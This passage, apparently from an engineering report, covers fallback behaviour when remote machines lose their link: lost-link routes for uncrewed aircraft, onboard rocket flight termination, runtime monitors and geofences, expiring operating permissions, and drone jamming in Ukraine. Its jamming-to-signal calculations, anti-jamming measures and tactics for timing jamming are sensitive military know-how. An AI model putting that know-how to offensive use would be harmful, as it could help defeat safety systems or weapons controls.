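*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) examines how long these phases should be. In a simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), air traffic controllers handled traffic between airports while one uncrewed aircraft lost its link. The controllers learned its new route either 1 or 4 minutes after the code appeared, and the aircraft left its old route either 2 or 4 minutes after that. They received this information automatically on their screens, on paper, or by voice from the remote pilot.

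The report recommends telling controllers the route within 2 minutes and having the aircraft wait at least another 4 minutes before turning. With paper or voice delivery, controllers took on average at least 2 minutes to enter the new route into their system, so many had not finished when the aircraft turned. The slowest entry took over 10 minutes, though nearly all took 7 or less. These entry times support a longer wait more strongly than the controllers' ratings do, which did not differ significantly between the two waiting times.

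The 2-minute limit has weaker support. The experiment tested delays of 1 and 4 minutes. Controllers preferred the shorter delay overall, but rated it worse than the longer one when the pilot read out the route. Some had not finished preparing for the loss of link when a seven-element route arrived over a busy radio channel. Automatic delivery was by far the most popular method, although one controller overlooked the small marker on the screen and never entered the route.

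Thompson and colleagues simulated only one lost aircraft at a time, with no altitude changes, and some controllers said real traffic would put them under more pressure. Their figures are therefore better read as minimums for moderate traffic than as proof that 4 minutes is always enough.

These times add up. The ICAO panel paper described earlier allows up to 4 minutes before an aircraft away from airports declares its link lost. If controllers receive the route 2 minutes later and the aircraft then waits another 4 minutes, it makes its first turn 10 minutes after the interruption began, having flown nearly 50 km at 160 knots (296 km/h). The designer must make sure that the aircraft has enough fuel for this and that its original route remains safe for that long.

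#### A predictable route can still be a bad one

*Guidance Material* (2023), known as DO-400, from the American standards organisation RTCA, recommends standard lost-link procedures for uncrewed aircraft flying on instrument flight plans in the United States. An engineer who helped write it said in Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* that the group started from the principle that aviation depends on predictability. The procedures cover every phase from taxiing to the end of the landing roll. They would let controllers anticipate an aircraft's behaviour without knowing its type or operator, and would replace lengthy waivers for individual aircraft. The document becomes official guidance only if the FAA adopts it.

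An arriving aircraft that loses contact continues to the last point that controllers cleared it to reach. If it is already on a published arrival route, it completes that route. It then goes to the starting point of the approach named in its flight plan, follows the approach and lands.

Sakakeeny and colleagues tested such procedures at NASA by simulating 99 cargo flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, 11 on each of nine routes. The simulation also replayed about 4,700 real flights from 18 January 2022 as surrounding traffic. The researchers counted how many other aircraft came too close to each cargo flight, which near an airport means within 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) horizontally and 1,000 feet (305 metres) vertically.

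From Shreveport, to the south-east, the standard lost-link procedure crossed one of the busiest areas in the country and passed directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport. When the 3-mile distance was applied to the whole flight, the median flight came too close to six other aircraft, compared with five on the ordinary route. A longer route around the busy area reduced this to three. From the other three directions, the median was also three on the lost-link routes, and two or three on ordinary routes.

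The procedure was predictable on every route, but the Shreveport route was still not a good choice. A controller would know exactly where the aircraft was going but would have to move several others out of its way. The solution is to publish a quieter route in advance for each direction, so that the aircraft avoids the traffic and controllers still know what to expect.

The replayed aircraft could not react, so the counts measure how much work a lost-link flight would create for controllers and pilots, not how many collisions it would cause. They come from one morning with little bad weather. The counts ranged from zero to eight on the same route, which suggests traffic at the time matters as well as the route.

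Landing is another obstacle. All the simulated flights had to use a landing system that can guide an aircraft down without anyone seeing the runway, and the airport had one at only one end of one runway. Sakakeeny and colleagues noted that no landing system was then certified for routine uncrewed use. An instruction to "continue and land" therefore requires equipment that many airports and aircraft lack.

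A lost-link flight cannot be completely predictable. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative*, writes for the international controllers' federation that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system remains active after the link is lost, so the aircraft may turn away from anything that comes close, including a military jet sent to inspect it. Collision avoidance is worth keeping active, but other pilots have to know that the aircraft may turn. An ICAO panel approved its remaining packages of rules for remotely piloted aircraft in March 2026, but the ICAO body that reviews them has recommended postponing the new part on international operations until November 2030.

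### Safe mode in space

Unlike aircraft, spacecraft can often stop most activities and wait. In safe mode, a spacecraft typically switches off its scientific instruments, keeps its power and temperature within limits, turns to a known orientation and listens for instructions. A fault on board usually triggers safe mode, but on some missions a long silence from Earth can also trigger it.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes while the probe switched to its backup computer. Sending a message and receiving a reply took about nine hours, but engineers found the cause and restored normal scientific work by 7 July. Waiting did little harm because the probe was coasting through empty space on the right course.

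The same response during the flyby would have ruined it. New Horizons was moving at about 14 km per second, so it would have travelled some 450,000 km during a single exchange with Earth. Its closest approach to Pluto was about 12,500 km. For the days around the flyby, engineers therefore programmed the probe to restart after a fault and continue with its stored plan.

Safe mode gains time only when the surroundings allow the machine to wait. A parked van can stay where it is for hours. A van stopped in a traffic lane becomes more of a problem the longer it waits, and a circling aircraft uses up the fuel it needs for landing.

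### When contact returns

A restored link can deliver an instruction that is no longer safe. Suppose a remote driver tells a van to move forward 8 metres through roadworks, and the connection fails before the message arrives. The network holds the message and delivers it 20 seconds later. By then, the van has stopped and a worker is standing in front of it. The instruction is genuine, and it was correct when the driver sent it.

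An expiry time prevents this. If movement commands are valid for, say, half a second, the van discards the delayed command. This check needs clocks that agree, so a designer might add a second check that doesn't rely on clocks. Each time contact returns, the van creates a new session number and refuses any movement command that carries an old one. For larger decisions, a command can also state the conditions it depends on, such as the van being stationary at a particular barrier, and the van rejects the command if they no longer hold.

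Stop orders need different treatment, because obeying an old one usually does less harm than ignoring a valid one. But an order that made sense when the van was in a side street may arrive when it is crossing railway tracks, in which case the van could clear the tracks before stopping. Accepting old stop orders also makes it easier for an attacker to record one and send it again, so this leniency should have a limit.

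When the signal returns, the van should keep control until a person takes over, carrying on with its fallback and finishing pulling in if it has already started. Before handing over control, it should report where it is, what it has done since contact ended and whether anything has failed. An operator can then look at current pictures and request control, and the van confirms that only that operator has it. Without this confirmation, two people might each send instructions, or each assume that the other is in charge.

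For aircraft, the pilot also has to coordinate with air traffic control. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a recovery period that begins when the link returns and ends when the flight is operating normally again. By the time the link returns, controllers may have moved other aircraft away from the lost-link route, so turning back to the original route immediately could create a new conflict. Their simulation assumed that the link never returned, so it did not measure this risk.

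Whether the van needs new authorisation to continue should depend on what may have changed while contact was lost. German rules for driverless vehicles require a person to assess the situation remotely after a vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition. That is sensible after a fault or a collision, but requiring approval after every brief interruption would occupy staff without making the van safer. The time limits in the table are illustrative.

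| What happened during the silence | What the van needs before continuing |
|---|---|
| It drove normally for less than 30 seconds | A stable link, but no new approval |
| It pulled in and waited for a few minutes | An operator's approval after viewing current pictures |
| Its permission to operate expired | A renewed permission |
| It may have hit someone, or someone may have tampered with it | An inspection on the spot and a new authorisation |
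| It left the area or conditions it was designed for | A new plan that includes a way to stop unaided |

Authorisation should also cover the task as it now stands. If the van was on its way to a closed street when contact ended, permission to restart its motor should not renew its earlier permission to enter. The operator has to check whether the street is still closed and who is in it. If the van is blocking a lane, the centre can first approve a short move to the kerb and decide on the rest of the trip after those checks.

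## Keeping limits on board for when no one can be reached

A remote override works only while the link does. To stop a machine when the link fails, designers can fit a simple onboard mechanism, separate from the main software, that enforces limits people set before the trip. Rocket engineers have taken this idea furthest, because a stray rocket can endanger a town within seconds and cannot pause in flight until contact is restored.

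### From a radio command to an onboard unit

Large rockets usually carry a flight termination system, often explosive charges that rupture the propellant tanks if the rocket goes off course. For decades, a safety officer on the ground followed each flight and could send the destruct command by radio. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, staff at a console would turn a key to destroy the rocket, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*.

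On many rockets, an onboard unit now decides whether to end the flight. Parker (2019), in *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, describes a NASA unit that weighs less than 1.3 kg. It gets the rocket's position and velocity from GPS and inertial sensors, which measure motion without any outside signal. It checks these against rules that staff load before the flight, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks one.

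Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, lists the types of rule in an earlier NASA prototype:

- A threshold rule limits a single value, such as speed.
- A boundary rule keeps the rocket inside a corridor or outside a forbidden zone. It can apply to the rocket itself or to its impact point, which is where it would come down if its engines stopped.
- A gate rule checks whether the rocket has crossed a line between two points.
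- A green-time rule limits how long the rocket may fly without valid tracking data.

Speed is one reason for the change. A NASA official told the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan in 2023 that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard unit takes milliseconds. Parker reports that saving the same three to five seconds leaves more room to fly, because the limits no longer have to allow for the distance covered while an officer decides. If the impact point moves at 2 km per second, for example, the limits can be 6 to 10 km further out.

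Automating the destruct decision can also save rockets. In Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, the former astronaut Bob Cabana argued that a safety officer may destroy a rocket near the edge of its flight corridor while its guidance is already steering it back. Because an automated system decides faster, it can wait long enough to detect the correction.

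Limits kept on board also cover more ground, because an onboard unit works anywhere it can determine its position, while a radio command normally needs a clear path from the transmitter to the vehicle. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) puts the typical radio horizon for flight tests at 40 to 60 km. Relays can extend it, but a relay through a high-orbit satellite adds at least 240 milliseconds to a round trip, and relay aircraft need crews and fuel.

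The old method also needed a lot of ground equipment. The general in charge at Cape Canaveral estimated that a launch relying on a destruct command from the ground used about 16 of the base's systems, compared with about five for a launch with an onboard unit. Salt air corroded the equipment, and animals chewed through the wires. A retired Air Force colonel told O'Callaghan that preparing the equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours.

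SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on an onboard unit on 19 February 2017, in a launch from NASA's Kennedy Space Center. The unit had flown on several earlier launches in "shadow" mode, alongside the system in charge.

### What the law requires and what people still decide

Since March 2026, the FAA (2026) has licensed all American commercial launches under a single set of rules, Part 450. eCFR's *Safety criteria* does not specify whether a person or an onboard unit must make the decision to abort a flight. But the US Space Force called for onboard units at its own launch sites by 2025.

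Part 450's strictest reliability standard applies if a foreseeable failure would cause, on average, more than one casualty per hundred occurrences in areas the operator does not control. The onboard part of the safety system must then have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, and any part on the ground must separately meet the same standard. If both parts only just meet it and both have to work, adding the ground link doubles the allowed chance of failure from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand.

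The limits must also allow for the delay before the system acts and for the possible loss of valid data. If tracking data become invalid, the system must end the flight whenever continuing could break a limit. But the limits must not cause an abort that puts the public at more risk than letting the rocket fly on.

That last requirement forces planners to make hard judgements before lift-off and write them into the onboard unit's rules. In 1996, for example, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course and crashed near a village, officially killing six people. A retired American officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to destroy it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

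People still write those rules, check that the unit holds the right ones, clear the danger area, judge the weather and approve the launch. They also investigate accidents and review each flight's data. The chief engineer of the Air Force wing at Cape Canaveral said the 2017 change "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process".

### Destroying a healthy rocket

On 5 March 2026, a Kairos rocket from the Japanese company Space One was flying normally when it destroyed itself 68.8 seconds after lift-off, at an altitude of about 29 km. According to Mynavi News' *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026), the company concluded that static electricity had probably caused electrical noise on a communication line inside the safety system. The line connected the unit on the third stage that decides whether to end the flight to the device on the first stage that carries out the decision.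 The noise made the communication software reset, as designed, but the safety system ended the flight before the connection returned.

Kairos has two copies of the safety system, but a fault in one was enough to end the flight. An earlier Mynavi News report, *3度目の挑戦も成功ならず、自律飛行安全システムに問題発生の可能性*, explains that the design ends the flight as soon as either copy fails, because nothing could stop the rocket if it flew on with one copy and that failed too. Space One had eliminated the radio link to the ground but still depended on a link inside the rocket, and had not allowed enough time for an ordinary reset. The company plans to remove static charge more thoroughly, make the equipment less sensitive to noise, and change the software so that a reset does not end the flight.

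Preset limits can also be stricter than a person would be. SpaceNews reports that the first Kairos rocket ended its own flight seconds after lift-off because its first-stage motor was underperforming. Mynavi News suggests that a human officer might have let the flight continue.

Human officers can also destroy healthy rockets. In May 2017, an officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with the rocket at an altitude of 224 km. The company traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment. These cases are too few to show which method leads to such mistakes more often.

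#### Why a second unit does not solve the problem

A backup unit that can destroy the rocket on its own makes the system less likely to fail to fire, but more likely to fire by mistake. Suppose each of two independent units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to fire when it should, and the same chance of firing when it should not. If either unit can destroy the rocket, the chance of failing to fire is one in a million, but the chance of firing by mistake is almost 1 in 500. If both have to agree, the two figures swap.

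Designers of uncrewed rockets generally prefer the risk of self-destruct charges firing wrongly to the risk of them not firing when needed. With a crew on board, a wrongful firing would destroy the rocket before the emergency escape system could work. NASA (2023) therefore requires that no two faults together can set off the charges on a crewed rocket. It wants this protection inside each unit, for example as several switches that must all close. It also wants the switches monitored in flight, because a switch that fails unnoticed leaves the unit closer to firing wrongly.

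NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) adds that the system may have to delay destroying the vehicle until the crew has escaped. Designers must also consider whether people should be able to override the system. Letting ground controllers override it would make it depend on a link again.

#### Bad data and weak explosives

An onboard unit cannot work reliably without reliable navigation data. In Simpson's account of the NASA prototype, one type of GPS receiver lost its signal at ignition during a 2006 test and never regained it. In a 2007 test, faulty GPS data caused one of two processors to register first-stage burnout and second-stage ignition too early. Neither test unit could destroy its rocket. A green-time rule gives the unit time to recover from lost data, but that time must be too short for the rocket to reach people.

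The limits also have to allow for the time between the onboard unit's destruct command and the rocket's breakup. On the first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket in April 2023, the onboard system issued the command and, according to the company, fired all its detonators, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 seconds before it broke up. Elon Musk said the system had taken too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer detonating cord. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but the delay was roughly ten times as long as the time an onboard unit saves by replacing a human officer.

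### Switching to a simpler controller

For most machines, runtime assurance is a better way to stay within limits than self-destruction. A monitor checks a complex controller while the machine is operating and switches control to a simpler one if necessary. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

The complex controller does the normal work. It may include machine learning, and nobody can prove that it is safe in every situation. The simple controller may only be able to brake, hover or climb, but engineers can test it thoroughly and sometimes prove mathematically that it works. The monitor determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

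The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine from crossing a limit. Engineers call the situations in which this is possible the recoverable set. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the machine could leave that set before the next check, whatever the complex controller does. If it could, the monitor switches immediately.

American F-16 fighters have an onboard system to stop pilots from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has almost no time left to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts late because pilots often fly low on purpose and would stop trusting a system that kept interrupting them.

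Simplex is harder to use on a road. A drone is usually safe once it is hovering, but a van that brakes in traffic may cause a collision behind it. The van's simple controller may therefore need to steer, detect other vehicles and find a place to stop, which makes it much harder to verify.

### How far from a boundary to switch

A geofence is a stored boundary that a machine must stay inside or keep out of. For a drone flying straight towards one, the monitor must switch at a distance of at least

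d = vt + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the drone's speed, t is the longest time before braking starts, a is the braking rate and e is the largest expected error in position. With illustrative values of 15 metres per second, 0.5 seconds, 3 metres per second squared and 3 metres, d is 7.5 + 37.5 + 3, or 48 metres.

This assumes the drone keeps a steady speed until it starts braking, but a faulty controller might speed it up. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for the half-second, the drone reaches 16.5 metres per second and needs 56 metres to stop. The table uses this worst case, except for the fixed-wing aircraft, which turns away at a constant speed because it cannot stop in the air.

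| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Drone at 15 metres per second, onboard monitor | 56 metres |
| Drone at 7.5 metres per second, onboard monitor | 21 metres |
| Drone at 15 metres per second, remote pilot who takes 2 seconds longer | 134 metres |
| Fixed-wing aircraft at 25 metres per second, banking at 30 degrees | 126 metres |

The drone could never fly across a field 100 metres wide at 15 metres per second, because it would always be within 56 metres of an edge. At half that speed, it could use the middle 58 metres. Wind can change these distances, so the monitor should use ground speed and a braking rate that the drone can achieve in a tailwind.

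Agte and colleagues explain that staff calculate a rocket or missile's geofences during planning and protect the files with a digital signature, which reveals tampering. How often the unit checks its position depends on how fast the vehicle moves and how much time the decision allows. For the drone, checking once a second instead of ten times a second would add 0.9 seconds to the delay, or at least 13.5 metres to the distance.

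Staff can also change some geofences during flight, although Agte and colleagues say this needs extra verification and explicit approval. For instance, a drone operator might need to close the airspace around a new fire. A cautious design would let remote commands tighten limits but never loosen them. Even then, a new boundary should not leave the drone inside a forbidden area with no permitted way out.

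### Making the monitor independent

The DART spacecraft's collision-avoidance function failed because it shared navigation data with the guidance system. A monitor needs its own way to measure what it limits. It also needs its own processor and power supply, and a direct connection to the brakes or motors. The main controller should not be able to change the limits or switch the monitor off.

The NASA prototype kept its safety unit as separate from the rocket's other systems as practical. Its software also had to produce a steady stream of pulses so that a separate circuit could detect if the software stopped. Part 450 requires separation between people too, with a team outside the development group testing safety-critical software.

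Even a small shared weakness can cancel much of the benefit of a second sensor. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 trips, and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. If 5 per cent of failures affect both sensors, they fail together about once in 20,000 trips, 50 times as often. Jamming, for example, can disable two GPS receivers at once. Agte and colleagues describe units that use inertial sensors and a barometer as well as GPS.

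Parker reported in 2019 that all American launch companies planned to use the same core safety software, and NASA's 2024 bulletin described a system built on it as the only one with Space Force approval. Sharing the software lets engineers concentrate their testing on one program, but an undiscovered flaw could affect rockets across the industry.

### Permission that runs out

A geofence cannot stop a van that stays inside its boundary and does something harmful that nobody thought to forbid. If the van needs an expiring permission to operate, staff who notice the problem but cannot send a stop order can still stop the van by not renewing the permission.

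In early flight termination systems, the ground station sent a continuous radio tone, and losing the tone for longer than a set time could end the flight. A railway can give a train permission to proceed that runs out at a place instead of a time. For software agents, the equivalent is an access credential that expires.

If staff refuse to renew a machine's permission, the machine can continue only until the current permission expires. With a ten-minute permission, the delivery van could travel up to 8.3 km at 50 km/h before that happens. A shorter permission limits the harm but causes more unwanted stops, because an outage can prevent renewal when nothing is wrong with the van.

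Suppose the centre renews permission continuously while the link works, so each outage starts with the full time left. If outages last m minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one lasts longer than a permission of L minutes is

e^(−L/m).

Under an exponential distribution, an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted. With a ten-minute permission and outages averaging two minutes, the chance that an outage outlasts the permission is e^(−5), or 0.0067. In an illustrative fleet of 1,000 vans with 6,000 outages a day, about 40 of those outages would lead to an unwanted stop.

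Very long outages may be more common than this formula predicts. In Fang and colleagues' Starlink data, about 103 outages lasted more than 5 seconds, but an exponential distribution matched to the share above 2 seconds would predict only about 21. The last column of the table uses an invented distribution with the same two-minute average but more very long outages, in which the chance of an outage lasting more than L minutes is 1/(1 + L/2)².

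| Permission | Farthest travel at 50 km/h | Unwanted stops a day, exponential | Unwanted stops a day, longer tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 493 | 490 |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 40 | 167 |
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km | 3 | 83 |
| 20 minutes | 16.7 km | 0.3 | 50 |

At five minutes, the two distributions give almost the same result, but at 20 minutes they differ by a factor of more than 180. A designer therefore needs records of the longest outages as well as the average. Renewing permission less often also causes more stops. If the centre renews the ten-minute permission only every five minutes, some outages start with little more than five minutes left, and the exponential distribution gives about 180 stops a day instead of 40.

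To choose how long a permission should last, a designer can compare the harm that an extra minute prevents with the harm it adds. Suppose an unwanted stop does 1 unit of harm, and once every ten days a van keeps going after staff have tried to stop it, doing 20 units of harm a minute. Each extra minute of permission then adds an average of 2 units of harm a day across the fleet. If outage lengths are exponentially distributed, going from 10 to 11 minutes avoids about 16 stops a day, but going from 15 to 16 avoids only 1.3, which is too few to offset the added harm, so the best length is about 15 minutes. With the longer-tailed distribution, it is about 27 minutes.

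Daily averages do not show when many vans stop at once. If a city's mobile network fails for half an hour, every van in the city with a ten-minute permission will stop about ten minutes in. A failure of the server that issues renewals would have the same effect, even if every link worked. The server needs a backup, and vans should start looking for a parking place before their permission expires.

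Staff must also be able to refuse renewal. If a server renews every permission automatically, renewal shows only that the server is running. The server could instead withhold renewal from any van that staff have flagged or that has stopped sending valid status reports. The timer should run in the independent monitor, where a fault in the driving software cannot reset it.

Once a parked van's permission expires, the system can block new trips. A van already on the road could slow down after five minutes without renewal and pull over before ten minutes have passed. An aircraft's permission has to expire while the aircraft still has enough fuel to reach its landing site.

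## Keeping the link under jamming, and what weapons may do without it

An expiring permission stops a machine that has lost contact for too long, whatever the cause, so an opponent can stop the machine by jamming the link until the permission runs out. Military designers have to expect jamming. In the war in Ukraine, they have dealt with it by strengthening the link, replacing the radio with a cable, or letting the machine do more by itself. If the machine is a weapon, they also have to decide which choices about using force it may make while nobody can reach it.

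### How the jammer's distance and power matter

A drone's receiver picks up the operator's signal and the jammer's noise together. Whether it can read the signal depends mainly on how strong each is when it arrives. In free space, with nothing in the way, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. The received power is

P × G × g × (λ/4πd)²,

where P is the transmitter's power, d is its distance from the receiver and λ is the wavelength. G and g are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas, which measure how strongly each favours the direction of the other.

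Dividing the jammer's received power (marked j) by that of the operator's signal (marked s) gives the jamming-to-signal ratio. If both use the same frequency, the wavelength cancels out:

J/S = (PⱼGⱼgⱼ)/(PₛGₛgₛ) × (dₛ/dⱼ)².

Suppose that all the gains are equal, that the operator's 1-watt transmitter is 5 km from the drone, and that a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from it. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone is 10 × 5², or 250. Such ratios are usually given in decibels (dB), ten times the ratio's base-10 logarithm, so the jamming is 24 dB stronger than the signal. A link that tolerates 10 dB, or jamming ten times as strong as the signal, falls 14 dB short. To keep the link, the operator would need 25 times the power or to move within 1 km of the drone.

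In this example, the jammer's closeness to the drone matters more than its power. At these power levels, the ratio is exactly 10 when the drone is equally far from the operator and the jammer. If they are 6 km apart, a drone flying straight from the operator towards the jammer loses its link after 3 km.

Jamming affects receivers, so a designer has to calculate each direction separately. The drone receives the commands, while the operator's station, 6 km from the jammer, receives the video. If the drone also transmits at 1 watt from 5 km away, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the station is only about 7, or 8 dB. A video link that tolerated 10 dB would keep working after the commands had stopped getting through, but video usually tolerates less jamming than commands do because it carries much more data.

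Hills, trees and buildings can weaken either signal. A jammer behind a ridge may have no effect, and a drone that descends behind a ridge may lose its link to the operator even without jamming. The formula therefore gives a first estimate, which field measurements should replace.

### What each countermeasure adds

The table lists the main ways to keep a link working under jamming.

| Measure | What it adds | What it costs |
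|---|---|---|
| Spread spectrum | Lets the receiver recover a signal weaker than the noise | A much wider band for the same data |
| Frequency hopping | Forces the jammer to cover many channels | More spectrum, and matching clocks at both ends |
| Directional antennas | Strengthen the signal or reduce the noise | Aiming, weight and complexity |
| Relays | Shorten the distance to the drone | More aircraft to fly and lose, and more delay |
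| A second band | Helps if the jammer covers only one | Another radio and antenna |
| Optical fibre | Removes the radio signal altogether | Weight, speed, range and preparation time |

Spread spectrum uses a code to spread the signal over a much wider band than the data needs. The receiver uses the same code to recombine the signal, but the jammer's noise stays spread out. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate, so commands sent at 10 kilobits per second over 1 megahertz gain a factor of 100. If the recovered signal must be ten times as strong as the remaining noise, the link still works when the jamming is ten times as strong as the signal, which is the 10 dB in the example.

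To withstand a ratio of 250, the commands would need 25 megahertz. Video at 5 megabits per second would need 12,500 megahertz for the same protection, far more than a drone operator could use. Designers can therefore protect a stop order much better than live video, so they have good reason to make sure the machine can receive and obey a stop order after the video fails.

With frequency hopping, the radio changes channel many times a second in an order the jammer does not know. If the jammer can block a tenth of the channels, a tenth of the messages are lost. Sending each command three times on randomly chosen channels reduces the share of commands lost to about one in 1,000. Repeating live video in the same way would triple an already large amount of data.

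An antenna that makes the operator's signal 25 times stronger toward the drone would close the 14 dB gap by itself. Its beam would be roughly 40 degrees wide, so the operator would have to keep it pointed at the drone. The drone can also combine several antennas to cancel noise from one direction. This works poorly if the jammer and operator are in the same direction from the drone, and each additional jammer in a new direction generally requires another antenna.

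A relay has to keep its own link to the operator, so in the 6 km example it can go at most halfway, 3 km from the jammer. A drone using that relay can cover half the remaining distance, to 4.5 km from the operator, and a second relay extends this to 5.25 km. Each relay halves the distance that is left, so relays of the same power never get the drone to the jammer. A satellite relay has a different geometry, but a service such as Starlink can fail for all its users at once.

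A second band helps little if the jammer covers both. If the jammer splits its 10 watts equally between them, the jamming is still 21 dB stronger than the signal on each band, only 3 dB less than before.

Designers can combine these measures, and their benefits in decibels add together. Using five times the bandwidth and an antenna with five times the gain contributes 7 dB each, which is enough to close the gap. But an opponent can respond with a stronger or closer jammer, so the machine still needs a fallback.

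### Losing satellite navigation as well

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a drone, and opponents often jam them along with the supervision link. An operator can use landmarks in the video to guide a drone that has lost only satellite navigation, and a drone that has lost only the link can fly home by satellite navigation. A drone that has lost both may have no reliable way to find its position and no operator to help.

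The drone can estimate its position with inertial sensors, but their errors accumulate. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure, the estimate is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five, whereas the earlier geofence calculation allowed for an error of 3 metres. An onboard boundary and a programmed flight home can therefore both fail when the operator cannot correct them.

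The link and satellite navigation are likely to fail together, because one jammer can block both. Some frequency-hopping radios also set their clocks by navigation satellites, so losing those signals can eventually break the link.

A designer should plan a fallback that needs neither the control link nor satellite navigation. A drone might match its camera images to a stored map, although this is harder at night or over featureless ground. It might also fly on a compass heading for a set time to leave the jammed area, or land at once. A driverless van has an advantage because it can follow the road with its cameras and measure distance by counting wheel turns.

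### An opponent can choose the moment

A designer can estimate how often accidental link failures will happen where the machine's fallback is dangerous, but an opponent can wait for such a moment and then jam the link. Someone with a jammer could try to strand a driverless van that stops when it loses its link on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. If a military drone returns home whenever it loses contact, an opponent can end its mission by jamming it and perhaps follow it back to its operator. If the drone lands instead, the opponent may capture it.

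An opponent who can choose when to jam the link changes the earlier calculation of when a machine should ask for help. When an unanswered request caused a harm of 5, asking was better if the chance of an answer exceeded 0.25. If the opponent can wait until an unanswered request would cause a harm of 50, that threshold rises to 0.94. Jamming also makes an answer less likely. A designer who expects an opponent should therefore base the calculation on the harm an unanswered request would cause at the worst moment when jamming is plausible.

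One remedy is to avoid places where the fallback would be dangerous. Another is to vary the fallback so that an opponent cannot predict it. Air traffic controllers need aircraft to behave predictably, so this second remedy suits a battlefield better than civilian airspace.

The most dangerous weapon design would be one that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails. An opponent could trigger that behaviour by jamming the weapon near civilians or the troops who launched it, and an ordinary radio fault could do the same. Losing contact should never give a machine more authority to use force.

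### Evidence from Ukraine

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) models, which an operator flies by watching live video from the aircraft. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times in September 2026, attributed about 70 per cent of Russian casualties to drones. Because these weapons matter so much, both sides have strong reasons to jam them and to find ways around jamming.

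#### Guidance for the last stretch

One answer to jamming is to have the drone guide itself once it is close to its target, so that it no longer needs constant manual control or a stable link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

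The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It was not a controlled comparison, so the two groups of drones may have faced different targets and amounts of jamming. Manufacturers also have a reason to report high figures. A success could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" instead of hitting a particular point. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, but its own ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

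CSIS also reports that attacks often need only one or two of these drones, compared with eight or nine without the technology. This is consistent with the reported success rates, since an attack would need about 8 drones on average at a 12 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But if both claims come from the same interviews, neither independently confirms the other. Autonomous navigation also helps inexperienced pilots, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain comes from surviving jamming.

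Target recognition used to work from about 300 metres. By the time of the CSIS study, it worked from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The table applies these distances to the earlier example, assuming the jammer is beside the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second.

| Distance at which the drone takes over | How far the link falls short there | Flight time left |
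|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 26 dB | 12 seconds |
| 1 km | 14 dB | 40 seconds |
| 2 km | 6 dB | 80 seconds |

If the drone takes over earlier, its link needs less protection. But it may then be impossible to call off the attack during the remaining flight, which is more than six times as long from 2 km as from 300 metres.

These drones were still a small part of Ukraine's arsenal in 2024. Its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, while the country built nearly 2 million drones in all. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled those machines remotely, so the attack still depended on links to their operators. At the time of the CSIS study, people still made the decisions to attack.

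#### Drones on a cable

Optical fibre lets an operator control a drone without a radio. The drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Sutea (2026) writes in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian forces entered its Kursk region.

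Ukraine's troops in Russia's Kursk region relied on one supply road. During seven months of fighting, Russian drones controlled through fibre-optic cable attacked vehicles along it, and Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles in the region than Russia did. Ukraine's forces withdrew in March 2025. The campaign is good evidence that the cable worked where radio was unreliable, but it doesn't show how much the cable contributed to Ukraine's losses and withdrawal, because the single road made vehicles easier to find and Russia also used guided bombs, large infantry assaults and North Korean troops.

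Ukrainian soldiers and analysts whom David Kirichenko interviewed for the think tank CEPA described the drawbacks of controlling drones by cable. The spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, so it is easier to shoot down. The drone also takes longer to prepare, and the loose cable can wrap around the wheels of passing vehicles. The cable can also reveal where the drone came from, and one Ukrainian unit followed some cables back to a Russian drone base and attacked it.

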